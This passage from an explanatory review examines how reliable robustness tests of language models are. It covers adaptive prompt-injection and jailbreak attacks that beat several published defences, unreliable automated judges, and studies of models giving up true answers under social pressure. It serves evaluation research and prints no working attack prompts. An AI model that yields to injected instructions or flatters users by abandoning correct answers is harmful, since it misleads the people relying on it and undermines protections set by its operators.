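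Attacks succeeded in the first round in 0% of battles against Opus, 0% against GPT-5.4 and 1.0% against Gemini. Over all 15 rounds, the success rates were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%. Both sets of figures come from the same recorded battles, so the models, scenarios and scoring are identical. Jain and colleagues give a slightly different range for 15 rounds, 8.3% to 19.0%, in the abstract they presented at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. The success rate was still rising at round 15, so even the higher figures depend on where the researchers stopped.

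An attacker with 15 attempts is more likely to succeed than one with a single attempt, even if it learns nothing along the way. To separate learning from repetition, Jain and colleagues gave some attackers 15 attempts without any memory of earlier ones. In three scenarios, attackers with memory won 13 of 36 battles, while attackers without it won none of 36. The experiment is small, but a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

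They also saved the inputs from 62 successful battles and replayed them. These attacks worked again in 67% of trials on the model they had beaten, but in only 12% of trials on the other two models. Static test sets are usually collections of attacks that beat some earlier model, so a new model may score well mainly because nobody wrote the attacks with it in mind.

A tester can't correct for this by adding a fixed margin to the static result. In *Proprietary Problems*, a study for the security vendor Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) found that models rank differently when attacked with single prompts than in longer conversations. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* reports that Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high attack success rate for single prompts but the lowest rate of all the models for conversations, about 8%.

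### Stronger attackers

A robustness result can also go out of date even if the model it describes hasn't changed. In November 2026, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind described an attack by 16 AI agents that work in teams and share notes (*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*). They ran it in 100 scenarios against several models, using different models as the attacker.

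The most robust defender was Gemini 4 Argon. Three weaker Gemini models attacked it with up to 150 queries per scenario, and none succeeded in the main comparison. Using the formula for zero failures, a tester with only those attackers could have put a 95% upper bound of about 3% on the success rate. But that bound applied only to the weaker attackers. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked a copy of itself with the same query limit, it succeeded in 13% of scenarios, and with up to 320 queries it succeeded in 34%.

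These figures aren't estimates of how often Gemini would do something harmful in use, because Kurakin and colleagues had switched off the protections outside the model, and the attacker's goal was usually a harmless action unrelated to the user's request. They chose such goals to test whether the model ignores planted instructions in general, not only those it recognises as dangerous.

### Small datasets and unreliable judges

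Besides weak attacks, small datasets and differences in set-up can also make results unreliable, including those of re-tests. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) note in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that common jailbreak datasets contain only 100 to 500 harmful requests, and that researchers often use a subset of as few as 40 or 50. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 42% to 58%, so a study of that size can't reliably rank two defences that differ by five points. Results also vary with the set-up. One standard attack on one small Llama model succeeded between 71% and 85% of the time across reasonable ways of running it. These uncertainties couldn't explain a change from 2% to 96%, but they could easily explain many of the smaller improvements that papers report.

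Automated judges can cause larger errors. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared several judges with human majority votes on 596 model answers. Three general chat models used as judges caught between 6% and 65% of the answers that people considered harmful. A purpose-built classifier caught 97%, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was a false alarm. The measured attack success rate could therefore be very low or inflated, depending on the judge.

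False alarms matter most when the attacker gets many tries and one recorded success is enough. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, 100 failed attempts will produce at least one false success 63% of the time. In one case in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an attack that samples many variants had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after a correction for false alarms. Re-tests that rely on such judges can make a defence look worse than it is. Nasr and colleagues guarded against this by checking their successful attacks by hand.

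Judges can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Rando and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a defence blocks every answer that a judge flags as unsafe and evaluators then use the same judge to score the defence. The defence always gets a perfect score, even if it lets through harmful answers that the judge misses.

Even an explicit rule can be hard to apply. Jain and colleagues used fixed checks, such as whether a protected password appeared in certain parts of the output. When they searched the whole output instead, including refusals that repeated the forbidden text, successes rose from 108 to 152 out of 945.

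A stronger attack might not reveal problems of this sort. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) kept the attack, prompts, defence and judge the same but varied the text the judge read during scoring. Depending on that text, the defence had a significant benefit in either three of four comparisons or none.

### Objections to the re-tests

The 12 defences aren't a random sample, so the re-test can't show what share of all published defences would fail. Researchers probably prefer to re-test defences they expect to break, and a failed attack makes a less exciting paper. Nasr and colleagues also left out defences in which the agent commits to its plan before it reads any untrusted text, because their attacks were bound to fail against these in most of the scenarios they selected. They add that such defences suit only some tasks.

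The evidence on defences outside the model is more encouraging, though thin. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups with more than 20,000 adaptive attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while a filter written in ordinary code let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested Progent, which checks each action against a list of permissions. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. The researchers work for a security company. They used one small model and one type of adaptive attack, which may have been weak. The share of tasks the agent completed under attack also fell, from 45% to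 27%.

A second objection is that the attackers had unrealistic advantages. Nasr and colleagues say they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not what resources that would take. Their search had access to the detectors' confidence scores, and the human competitors could watch the agent's reasoning and actions. Real attackers usually have less information, as Anthropic pointed out about its own adaptive tests. Defenders that remember earlier attempts also do better. In one experiment by Jain and colleagues, memory cut the attack success rate from 57% to 31%.

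These are good reasons not to treat a 95% success rate as a forecast of what will happen to a typical user. But an attacker can often get an account for the same product and practise in private. This would probably be worthwhile, since two thirds of the saved attacks in the replay experiment worked again on the same model. An amateur could also easily send the median number of queries, which ranged from 13 to 110.

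Static tests are still useful for other purposes. A developer can rerun a saved set of attacks after every update, and a sudden rise in successful attacks is a sign that the update has damaged a protection. The developer should run each attack several times, because about a third of the replays on the same model failed. A small static set can also show that a system is weak. Beyer and colleagues cite a study that demonstrated very high attack success with only 50 requests.

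### Certified robustness

A certificate avoids the search for attacks altogether. It is a mathematical proof that no change within a stated set can alter the model's output by more than a stated amount. For an image classifier, the set might be every version of a photo in which no pixel has changed by more than 8/255, and the proof would show that all of them get the same label. Schwinn and colleagues explain how this relates to testing:

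largest change an attack has found ≤ true worst-case change ≤ limit proved by the certificate

After a failed attack, the true value could still be anywhere between zero and the certificate's limit. Most results for language models, including the 720 failed attempts on Claude Code, have no certificate and therefore no proved limit.

The guarantee covers only the stated set of changes to an input. A certificate for small pixel changes, for example, doesn't cover a rotated photo or one with a sticker on it.

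Certificates are much harder to obtain for language models. With images, researchers can limit how much an attacker may change the pixels, but Rando and colleagues note that researchers almost always let someone attacking a language model write anything. One could try to prove that no two typing errors would change an answer, but the proof wouldn't cover rephrasing, flattery or planted instructions. Schwinn and colleagues add that most certification methods were very slow or couldn't handle even large image datasets, and that the size of language models makes these problems worse.

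Some developers therefore try to guarantee limits on what an agent can do, whatever text it reads. CaMeL, which fixes the plan in advance, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it before the agent acts. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injections succeeded against CaMeL within its threat model. That threat model excludes attacks that affect only text, such as by making a summary misleading. CaMeL's developers also demonstrated two ways information could leak indirectly.

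Readers need to check a defence's assumptions even when the paper's title calls it "provable". The paper that introduced MELON has "Provable defense" in its title, but Nasr and colleagues got past MELON 95% of the time once the attacker knew how it worked. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) makes a more careful claim in its subtitle, "A proven boundary and a measured defense". It proves that untrusted text cannot authorise an action, and none of 12 adaptive attempts did so. Its measured defence, against text that changes the model's answer, stopped 94% of static attacks. Adaptive attackers did somewhat better, and sometimes got the model to reply with a translation or a haiku.

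## Whether resistance to one manipulation carries over to others

Repeat attacks test a system against a stronger version of the same threat, but buyers often need to know about a different one. They may have read that a model keeps its answers when users insist, and want to know whether it also does so when a user cites an expert, writes in broken English or pastes in a long document. To find out, researchers apply several manipulations to the same models and questions.

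### Thirteen manipulations on the same questions

*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) compared 13 manipulations on 56 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models came from six families and had 0.3 billion to 32 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each prompt contained a factual question with two options, the true answer and a plausible wrong one.

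The researchers kept only questions that the model could already answer, meaning that it favoured the true answer when it wasn't being manipulated and produced that answer at least once in 20 attempts without seeing the options. Most of the remaining questions were easy for the model, with a median of 19 correct attempts out of 20. Combining the questions with the 13 manipulations gave about 147,000 observations.

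Eight manipulations supported the wrong answer. The other five were controls that added social detail without supporting either answer. In four of them, the user claimed to be a child, an undergraduate, a PhD or a professor. In the fifth, the user offered a reward without saying what for.

| Manipulation | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| An expert endorses the wrong answer | 55% |
| A random person endorses it | 46% |
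| The user believes it, from very unsure to very sure | 17%, 24%, 34%, 47% |
| The user offers money for it | 33% |
| Most people endorse it | 21% |
| Controls that endorse neither answer | below 1% |

### Truth margin and manipulation sensitivity

A flip rate combines two quantities, which De Marez and colleagues measured separately. The truth margin is how strongly the model favours the true answer in a neutral prompt:

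truth margin = ln P(true answer) − ln P(wrong answer)

Manipulation sensitivity is how far a manipulation moves the truth margin. The model switches to the wrong answer when the manipulation lowers that margin by more than its original size.

In this invented example, two models receive the same question and the same manipulation. Each percentage is the probability a model gives to the true answer.

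| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Truth margin | 2.0 (88%) | 4.0 (98%) |
| Push towards the wrong answer | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Margin afterwards | −0.5 (38%) | 1.0 (73%) |
| Result | Flips | Keeps its answer |

Model B is the more sensitive of the two, but a tester who records only flips would call it robust. It kept its answer because its starting margin was larger. A manipulation that pushed it by 5 would flip it, and so would the original push of 3 on a question where its margin was 2.

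The pattern was similar for instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. On identical questions, instruction tuning cut the flip rate from 23.3% to 16.3%. The assistants had much larger truth margins than their base models. But once De Marez and colleagues allowed for the wider spread of the assistants' margins, they could detect no difference in sensitivity to manipulation. The assistants did better mostly because they favored the truth more strongly.

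### Opposite headlines from the same models

A researcher who tested only the professor's claim would have found a flip rate below 1%, and might have written "Language models resist social pressure". Another who tested only the expert's endorsement would have found a rate of 55%, and might have written "Language models abandon the truth under social pressure". Both would have used the same models and questions, and neither would have made an experimental error.

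Comparisons between models can go wrong in the same way. Instruction tuning reduced the flip rate by 9.1 percentage points when the user stated a belief and by 6.3 points when the prompt cited other people. With a bribe, the reduction was 0.7 points, and the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 3.4 to an increase of 1.9. A study that used only bribes would have found no clear benefit from the training.

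That small net change is the result of much larger changes in opposite directions. Out of 3,588 paired observations with a bribe, the instruction-tuned models kept 327 answers that the base models had given up, and gave up 301 that the base models had kept.

The results also depended on which models were tested. In models above 7 billion parameters, instruction tuning fairly consistently improved resistance to each model's most damaging manipulation. In smaller models the results were mixed, and where instruction tuning did harm, it raised the worst flip rate by a median of 42 points.

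### What the ranking of manipulations has in common across models

Even so, the relative strength of different manipulations is fairly predictable across models. De Marez and colleagues ranked the manipulations by flip rate for each model and compared each ranking with the overall one. The median rank correlation was 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. The broad tiers, such as expert endorsement above majority opinion, held in 52 of the 56 models.

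The 0.93 correlation may overstate how closely the models agree. If it includes the five controls, models that agreed only on placing those at the bottom, and otherwise ranked the manipulations at random, would still have an average correlation of about 0.71. But the stability of the tiers is good evidence that the models agreed on more than where the controls belong.

A shared ranking supports only a limited inference, from stronger manipulations to weaker ones. If a new model of this type rarely switches to a wrong answer that an expert endorses, it will probably also resist a hesitant user, but a model that resists a hesitant user may still give way to an expert. Someone who can run only one test should therefore choose the manipulation that has done the most damage to similar models.

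The kind of pressure that flips the most correct answers can differ between models. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (Pokharel and Agrawal, 2026) tested three models with four kinds of pressure, none of which named a specific wrong answer. GPT-5.4 mini was most vulnerable to a flat assertion that it was wrong, which flipped 39% of its correct answers on one question set and 48% on another. An emotional appeal flipped only 16% and 18%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the emotional appeal flipped the most, at 60% and 76%.

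The weakest pressure, though, was the same for all three models, a mild "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Three models are far fewer than 56, and the four kinds of pressure differ from those De Marez and colleagues used, so the studies don't contradict each other. But a tester who tried only the emotional appeal on GPT-5.4 mini, because it was the worst case for Llama, would have missed the larger weakness.

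Remedies don't always carry over either. When Pokharel and Agrawal reframed the exchange as one involving a third person, the rate at which Qwen 2.5 7B gave up correct answers fell by 19 points on one question set, but Llama's rose by 14 points on the other. Asking the models to reason step by step helped all three.

Changes that involve no social pressure also affect models unevenly. *Brittlebench* (2026) measured how much performance dropped when researchers altered different parts of a prompt. Claude Opus 4.5 was relatively robust to padding, but when the changes affected individual words or added context, its performance dropped about as much as that of open-weight models.

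### Small average changes and large individual ones

Resistance may also fail to carry over from one question to the next. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put a string of meaningless made-up words, about 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long, in front of benchmark questions. The text contained no information about the answer and no pressure to change it. Each model answered every question 20 times without the text and 20 times with it.

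For each question, the researchers calculated the change in the share of correct answers, and then summarised the changes in three ways:

- The average change lets gains and losses cancel out.
- Instability is the average size of the change, ignoring whether it is a gain or a loss.
- Worst-tail degradation is the average loss among the tenth of questions that suffered most.

Suppose a model gets each of ten questions right 80% of the time. The added text raises its accuracy on one question to 100%, lowers it on another to 60%, and leaves the rest unchanged. The average change is zero, the instability is 4 percentage points, and the worst-tail degradation is 20 points.

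The measured results for two models show how much the average can hide. All the figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Model and question set | Accuracy without the text | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.5, GPQA (graduate science) | 63.8 | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.5, SimpleQA (short facts) | 50.0 | −0.9 | 2.4 | 11.0 |
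| Mistral Large 3, MMLU-Pro | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| Mistral Large 3, GPQA | 50.7 | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Mistral Large 3, SimpleQA | 28.7 | −1.8 | 9.6 | 51.6 |

On SimpleQA, the average changes in accuracy for GPT-5.5 and Mistral Large 3 differ by less than one percentage point. But on the worst-affected tenth of questions, GPT-5.5 lost 11 points and Mistral Large 3 lost more than 50. Average accuracy alone would make them look about equally robust.

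Selecting the worst tenth of questions exaggerates the degradation, because some questions will look worse by chance even if the text has no effect. Zhang and colleagues estimated this false degradation and subtracted it. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, chance accounted for 10.6 of the raw 20.6 points. They also used half of the answers to select the worst questions and the other half to measure the loss, which was 12.0 points for GPT-5.5 and 51.8 for Mistral Large 3. The contrast between the two models therefore isn't an artefact of the correction.

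The affected questions differed between models. The correlation between two models' changes on the same MMLU-Pro questions averaged 0.00. Random noise can't explain this, because when the researchers split each model's answers into halves, the affected questions were fairly consistent between the two halves. So a tester can't use one model to find the questions on which another will fail.

Results for one kind of irrelevant text only weakly predicted results for another. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by random web pages, random tokens and earlier questions and answers had an average correlation with each other of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA. The changes from 10 tokens of made-up words had a correlation of 0.59 with those from 100 tokens, but only 0.08 with those from 10,000. A model that still answers a question correctly after a short distraction may therefore get it wrong after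 a long one.

These results come from models with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. A little reasoning sharply reduced both instability and worst-tail degradation in GPT-5.4, though results on some questions still got much worse. A company that uses the model with reasoning should expect better results than the headline figures, but would have to run its own test to learn how much better.

### Language, persona and combined errors

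Pokharel and Agrawal asked the same questions in six languages. Qwen 2.5 7B was most accurate in English but abandoned its answers most often there. On their TruthfulQA questions, which target common misconceptions, it answered 70% correctly in English but abandoned its answer in 64% of the trials that followed a correct answer. In Japanese, it answered 60% correctly and abandoned its answer in only 10% of such trials. GPT-5.4 mini was the most accurate of the three models and abandoned its answers least often, with much smaller differences between languages.

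The researchers translated the pressure prompts with Claude Opus 4.7 and checked them with the help of two native speakers. Some of the difference may still come from how forceful a phrase sounds in each language. Whatever the cause, a test of Qwen in Japanese alone would have greatly overstated its resistance in English.

Changing a model's assigned role can change how well it resists jailbreaks, even when the user's message stays the same. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the jailbreak attempts fixed and changed only the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. They used ordinary personas and roles unrelated to safety. The attack success rate rose from 2% to 58% for one model and, with a different attack, fell from 54% to 2% for another.

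Without a jailbreak, harmful requests never succeeded under any of the main personas, so a developer who tested the personas and the jailbreaks separately would have missed the effect. No persona was safer across all the models and attacks. The seven models were fairly old and small, so the size of the effect may be different in current commercial systems.

Liu and colleagues measured a milder combination, in which they first rewrote questions in synthetic non-native English and then added typing errors. To compare the combined effect with the separate ones, they calculated:

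interaction = (loss from rewriting + loss from typos) − loss from both

The interaction is positive when the combination did less damage than the sum of its parts and negative when it did more. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-5.2 scored 96.8% with clean text. One kind of rewriting reduced this to 71.7%, the heaviest typos to 91.0%, and the two together to 64.6%. The interaction is 25.1 + 5.8 − 32.2, or −1.3 percentage points, so adding the separate losses would have predicted the combined loss well.

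That was typical of the mathematics problems. On two multiple-choice sets, the combined loss was on average somewhat smaller than the sum of the separate losses. In conversations, which a judge model scored from 0 to 5, DeepSeek-V3.2 lost about 0.15 points more than the sum and Qwen 2.5 7B lost about 0.12 points less. Adding up separate results therefore gives a reasonable first estimate for questions with fixed answers, but a poor one for open conversation.

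Human raters found that only 60% to 73% of the sampled rewrites, depending on the style, kept both the meaning and the necessary information of the original questions. Some of the 25 points that GPT-5.2 lost may therefore come from questions that no longer had the same answer.

The same typos also affected some tasks much more than others. The heaviest typos lowered GPT-5.2's score by about 25 points on a test of following explicit instructions, but by less than one point on a test in which a judge compared its answers with reference answers. A single robustness score for typos would have misstated the effect on both tasks.

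### Emotional context in six commercial models

Most of the experiments so far concern questions with a correct answer. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (Shin, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied advice instead. In three scripted scenarios, a user planned a drastic step on weak evidence, such as quitting a job to write full time with about 500 followers and $75 a month in income. The researchers presented the same facts over the same number of turns, once neutrally and once with expressions of burnout, loneliness or desperation. An automated judge scored how strongly the model encouraged the plan, from 0 to 100.

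Across the six models, emotional wording raised the average score from 18.6 to 31.5. Five models became significantly more encouraging, with increases of 10 to 23 points. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, whose score went from 10.1 to 6.9, with a 95% interval for the change of −8.1 to +1.6 points.

This interval is decent evidence that Opus did not become much more encouraging in these three scenarios. Its upper end is well below 10.4 points, the smallest increase among the other models. Opus's low starting score doesn't explain the result, because GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini started lower and their scores still rose. A second judge also found that Opus's score fell slightly, by 2.2 points.

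The result doesn't show that emotion has no effect on Opus. The interval includes a fall of eight points, which would be most of Opus's starting score, and showing that there was no important change would require an equivalence test. If the true effect is a fall, Opus was more cautious with emotional users, which may well be desirable but would still be an effect of emotion.

Each condition had only 18 conversations with Opus, from three scripts run six times each. As with the repeated Claude Code scenarios, this is weak evidence about other cases, such as decisions to end a marriage or stop taking a medicine.

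There is even less reason to extend the result to other models or manipulations. Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the same company, rose by 14.8 points. Prompt injection often succeeded against Opus 4.8 itself in Anthropic's browser test when the model had no extra safeguards, so calling it "resistant to manipulation" based on the emotional test would have been badly wrong.

Shin and colleagues also came close to publishing a false result. In their first round of data, technical limits cut off many of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers after a few words and left some of GPT-5.5's empty. Both models appeared robust to emotional wording. After they fixed the settings and collected the answers again, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the largest increase of all six models, at 22.6 points, and GPT-5.5 had an increase of 13.2 points.

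### The argument that robustness follows competence

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue more optimistically in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that models become robust on a task once they master it, so researchers may be able to put less effort into measuring robustness separately. If that is right, a buyer could learn much of what they need to know about untested manipulations from a high accuracy score.

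One study tested nine open-weight models on 100 questions from each of six datasets. Each question came in 24 versions, which combined different wordings, numbers of worked examples, stray characters and randomness settings. A model counted as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer all 24 times. Across models and datasets, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness. On film reviews, where every model was at least 95% accurate, the models were robust on between 81% and 94% of the questions.

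Other studies support part of this argument. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) analysed 132,000 prompt variations and found that prompts with higher average performance were also more stable when their style changed. In De Marez and colleagues' terms, a competent model tends to have larger truth margins, so changing its answer takes stronger manipulation.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, found direct evidence that some of the risk carries over. They trained a simple statistical model on several kinds of rewritten question and used it to predict which correct answers would fail under a kind left out of the training data. For Qwen3-32B, the statistical model gave a failure a higher risk score than a non-failure 95% of the time. Qwen3-32B's original margin in favour of the correct answer was a good predictor by itself, at 87%.

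Someone has to run a new rewrite before the full prediction can estimate its risk because, besides the original margin, the prediction uses measurements of how each rewrite changes the model's internal state. The individual failures also depended on the order of the answer options. When Hu and colleagues tried four orders on a separate set of questions, 28 of the 32 rewrites that caused a failure did so in only one order, and none did so in all four.

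The 92.4% figure is less useful for choosing between models than it seems. Average accuracy ranged from 45% on the hardest dataset to 97% on the easiest, so much of the pattern comes from comparing hard tasks with easy ones. A buyer is usually choosing among several models for one task. On a reading comprehension dataset, two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, differed by about one point in accuracy, but the larger was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%.

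Consistency can also be a poor sign of competence, because a score that is nearly always zero has little room to vary. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues drew on an existing benchmark of questions about tables, which measures robustness by how little a model's score varies. On the benchmark's financial questions, Llama 3.1 8B had the highest robustness score of 14 models but an accuracy of 4%.

Much of the disagreement with the other studies comes from the choice of manipulation. Rewording and stray characters don't favour a particular wrong answer and probably have only a small effect, so a large truth margin protects well against them. An expert's endorsement favours one wrong answer, and an adaptive attacker keeps looking for a manipulation strong enough to overcome the margin. De Marez and colleagues' models could usually produce the correct answers to the test questions, but the expert's endorsement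 still flipped their answers 55% of the time. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions may not extend to strong attacks or to models that use tools, and they tested no closed commercial models.

The results for Qwen in English and Japanese are harder to judge. Higher accuracy can go with more flips, but accuracy doesn't measure truth margin, since an answer counts as correct whether the model gives it a 51% or a 99% probability. Qwen may have been right more often in English but with smaller margins, or the English pressure may have pushed it further. Pokharel and Agrawal did not measure margins, so their data can't show which explanation is right.

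Zhang and colleagues' results conflict with the broader claim that competence matters more than the model itself. GPT-5.4 and Mistral Large 3 had similar accuracy on SimpleQA, 31.0% and 28.7%. But in the worst-affected tenth of questions, the made-up words reduced accuracy by 7 points for GPT-5.4 and 52 points for Mistral. These words contained no argument for a wrong answer, so the type of pressure can't explain the difference. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues may have seen less of this because the random strings they added were only 70 characters long.

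Training can also improve accuracy while worsening stability. In a separate test with shorter irrelevant text, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 4 12B was more accurate than its base model (78.5% compared with 58.5%), but its worst-tail degradation was also higher (40.7 points compared with 24.5).

Evidence from AI agents points in a similar direction, though less clearly. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and found that capability gains over 24 months of releases had brought only small improvements in reliability. But their overall reliability score also covers consistency and predictability, which they identify as the areas most in need of research. Robustness may therefore have improved faster than the overall score.

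When a model has mastered a task, its high accuracy is decent evidence that small changes in wording will rarely change its answers. It is much weaker evidence that the model will stay accurate when given long irrelevant documents, and weaker still that it will do so when someone is trying to get a particular wrong answer.

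## How far papers and their summaries claim more than was tested

A researcher who has tested one manipulation on a few models can name the manipulation and the models in the abstract, or make a claim about language models in general. Several teams have measured how broadly or strongly authors word their claims, mostly by having language models read thousands of papers. No team focused on robustness papers, so the figures are only indirect evidence about them.

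### Conclusions about AI as a class

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, May 2026, revised September 2026) is the largest of these audits. It searched OpenAlex, a database of academic publications, and found 112,303 records from 2022 to early 2026 that matched keywords such as "ChatGPT". Of these, 18,574 met its criteria, which included testing a named model on an applied task and reporting a numerical result. Most of these papers measured capability, such as how well a model diagnoses patients or writes code.

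A DeepSeek language model classified each abstract's conclusion, using the title and abstract, as being about the tested model (such as "GPT-4o mini missed many diagnoses") or about AI as a class (such as "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis"). After correcting for labelling errors, Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts drew a class-level conclusion (95% interval 47.3% to 57.9%).

The correction is large because the DeepSeek model had put only about 42% of abstracts in that group. To measure its errors, the two researchers independently labelled a sample of papers, and a language model settled their disagreements under Gringras's direction. Against these labels, the DeepSeek model correctly identified about 75% of class-level conclusions and 95% of model-specific ones. These error rates lead to an undercount. If 530 of 1,000 abstracts are class-level, the model finds about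 400 of them and wrongly adds about 20 of the other 470, for a total of 420, or 42%. The correction reverses this calculation to estimate the true share from the observed 42%.

The estimate is 50.2% if one researcher's labels are treated as correct and 58.6% if the other's are. The reference set also included only two papers from outside the audit's five main fields, although such papers make up more than a third of the total. If papers outside those fields are left uncorrected, the estimate falls to 48.5%. "About half" is therefore a fair summary.

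Class-level conclusions also seem to be getting more common. In the uncorrected labels, the odds that a paper drew one rose by about 23% with each year of publication. In the reference labels, the share of papers that drew one was 42.4% for 2022 to 2024 and 59.9% for 2025 and 2026.

The share of papers that claim more than they tested could be lower or higher than 52.5%. The audit puts a paper that tested twenty models in the same group as a paper that tested one cheap model if both draw conclusions about "language models", so the figure may include papers whose claims are reasonable. It also leaves out other kinds of overclaiming. An abstract that names GPT-4o mini but generalizes from a single scripted objection to "social pressure" would count as model-specific.

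A claim that goes beyond what was tested may still be true. Suppose someone had tested only three of De Marez and colleagues' 56 models and claimed that language models give way to experts more readily than to majorities. Three models would be weak evidence for that claim, but the pattern held in 52 of the 56. To find out whether a broad claim is false, someone has to test more of the cases it covers. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the studies they audited, and they say their audit can't show whether a newer model would have reversed a result.

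### Missing dates and settings

Even readers of the full paper often can't work out exactly what the researchers tested. Gringras and Salahshoor's software could extract details of the testing from the full text of 4,757 papers, and only 18.4% of those gave the evaluation date (28% in medicine and 5% in coding). A missing date matters most when a paper identifies the model only as "ChatGPT", because that name has covered a long series of models.

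Papers also often omitted model settings, and only 36 of 3,052 reported every setting that applied to their model. Among 524 full texts about models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% reported whether it was on. In a robustness paper, that setting could account for most of the result, since even a little reasoning made GPT-5.4 much more stable in Zhang and colleagues' tests with irrelevant text.

These full texts come from the quarter of papers with an accessible PDF, and they overrepresent medicine and education, so they are not a random sample. Reporting may also be better in prominent journals. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an earlier check of 159 papers in leading medical journals, in which 50.9% of the papers gave the date when the researchers queried the model.

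### Positive and negative results

Gringras and Salahshoor's main example is an invented case of a negative claim. Researchers in a clinical study test GPT-4o mini without reasoning or tools, and conclude in their abstract that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis". A news article reports this as "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and a doctor who reads it dismisses systems that nobody tested. The example therefore illustrates too little trust in AI rather than false confidence.

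Most of the audit is about papers that test outdated models, which also leads them to claim more than they tested. In the median paper, the best model tested was 10.45 points behind the best one available on an index of general capability, or nearly a full model generation. Among papers that gave their evaluation date, the median gap was 3.5 points. A broad claim based on an outdated model will usually understate what current AI can do. For robustness, it is harder to predict whether the claim will be too high or too low, because attackers improve along with the models they attack.

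The audit compared how outdated the models were in papers with positive and negative conclusions. Models in the negative papers were on average 0.29 points closer to the frontier (95% interval from 0.79 points closer to 0.20 points further away). The average gap was therefore probably about the same for both kinds of paper, though the labels for the conclusions were less reliable than planned.

The audit had no hypothesis about whether authors generalise more readily from reassuring results than from alarming ones, although its data include both labels for most papers. The answer would be more useful for understanding false confidence.

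### Claims compared with the evidence in the same paper

*RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring overstatement, because it compared claims with the evidence in the rest of each paper. The 10,641 claims came from the abstracts and introductions of 872 papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS, two machine-learning conferences.

Eight language models voted first on which sentences were the authors' own claims, and then on which passages, figures and tables supported each one. Each model then scored every claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated), once using only the paper and again with each peer review as extra context. Seeing a review raised the scores slightly, by 0.028 on average.

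In one case study, James and colleagues reworded a claim from a published paper in several ways without changing the evidence, then scored each version with a smaller model trained on the dataset. The wording "we formally prove" scored 0.85 because the paper contained only experiments, while describing the effect as "one of several dynamics" brought the score down to 0.1. Since the evidence stayed the same, the method can respond to wording alone, at least in this example.

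To check the models' scores, two raters with PhD-level training scored 30 claims each. Their agreement with the models was 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. James and colleagues call this "substantial", but "moderate" seems fairer. Thirty claims are also too few to show how well the models detect a widened scope in particular, as opposed to boastful wording or missing detail.

James and colleagues built the dataset to train and test software that detects overstatement. They mainly report how well models reproduce the scores, and they don't give a share of overstated claims to compare with the 52.5%. They also kept only papers whose reviewers had all given the same overall rating, which should make the reviews more consistent but makes the sample less typical.

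### Stronger wording since 2023

Authors with strong results can reasonably use strong words, so a count of confident phrases is a poor measure of exaggeration. *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (Qiu, Chen and Li, 2025) therefore held the results fixed. For each of 8,485 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025, a language model wrote 30 alternative abstracts from the same methods and results, in styles from cautious to visionary. A judge model then decided whether the real abstract or the alternative made stronger claims. In a check of 69 comparisons, human majority votes agreed with the judge 88% of the time.

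The wording became slightly weaker from 2018 to 2022 and much stronger after 2023. Qiu and colleagues attribute most of the increase to authors using language models as writing assistants. In papers from 2024 and 2025, they estimate that models wrote 20.9% of the text in the tenth of abstracts with the strongest wording and 9.0% in the tenth with the weakest. Two thirds of the 30 styles also produced stronger wording than the original abstracts.

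The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is only a correlation, and authors who like bold claims may also be more likely to use writing assistants. The scores also don't show which abstracts overclaimed, because a cautious alternative may undersell a good result.

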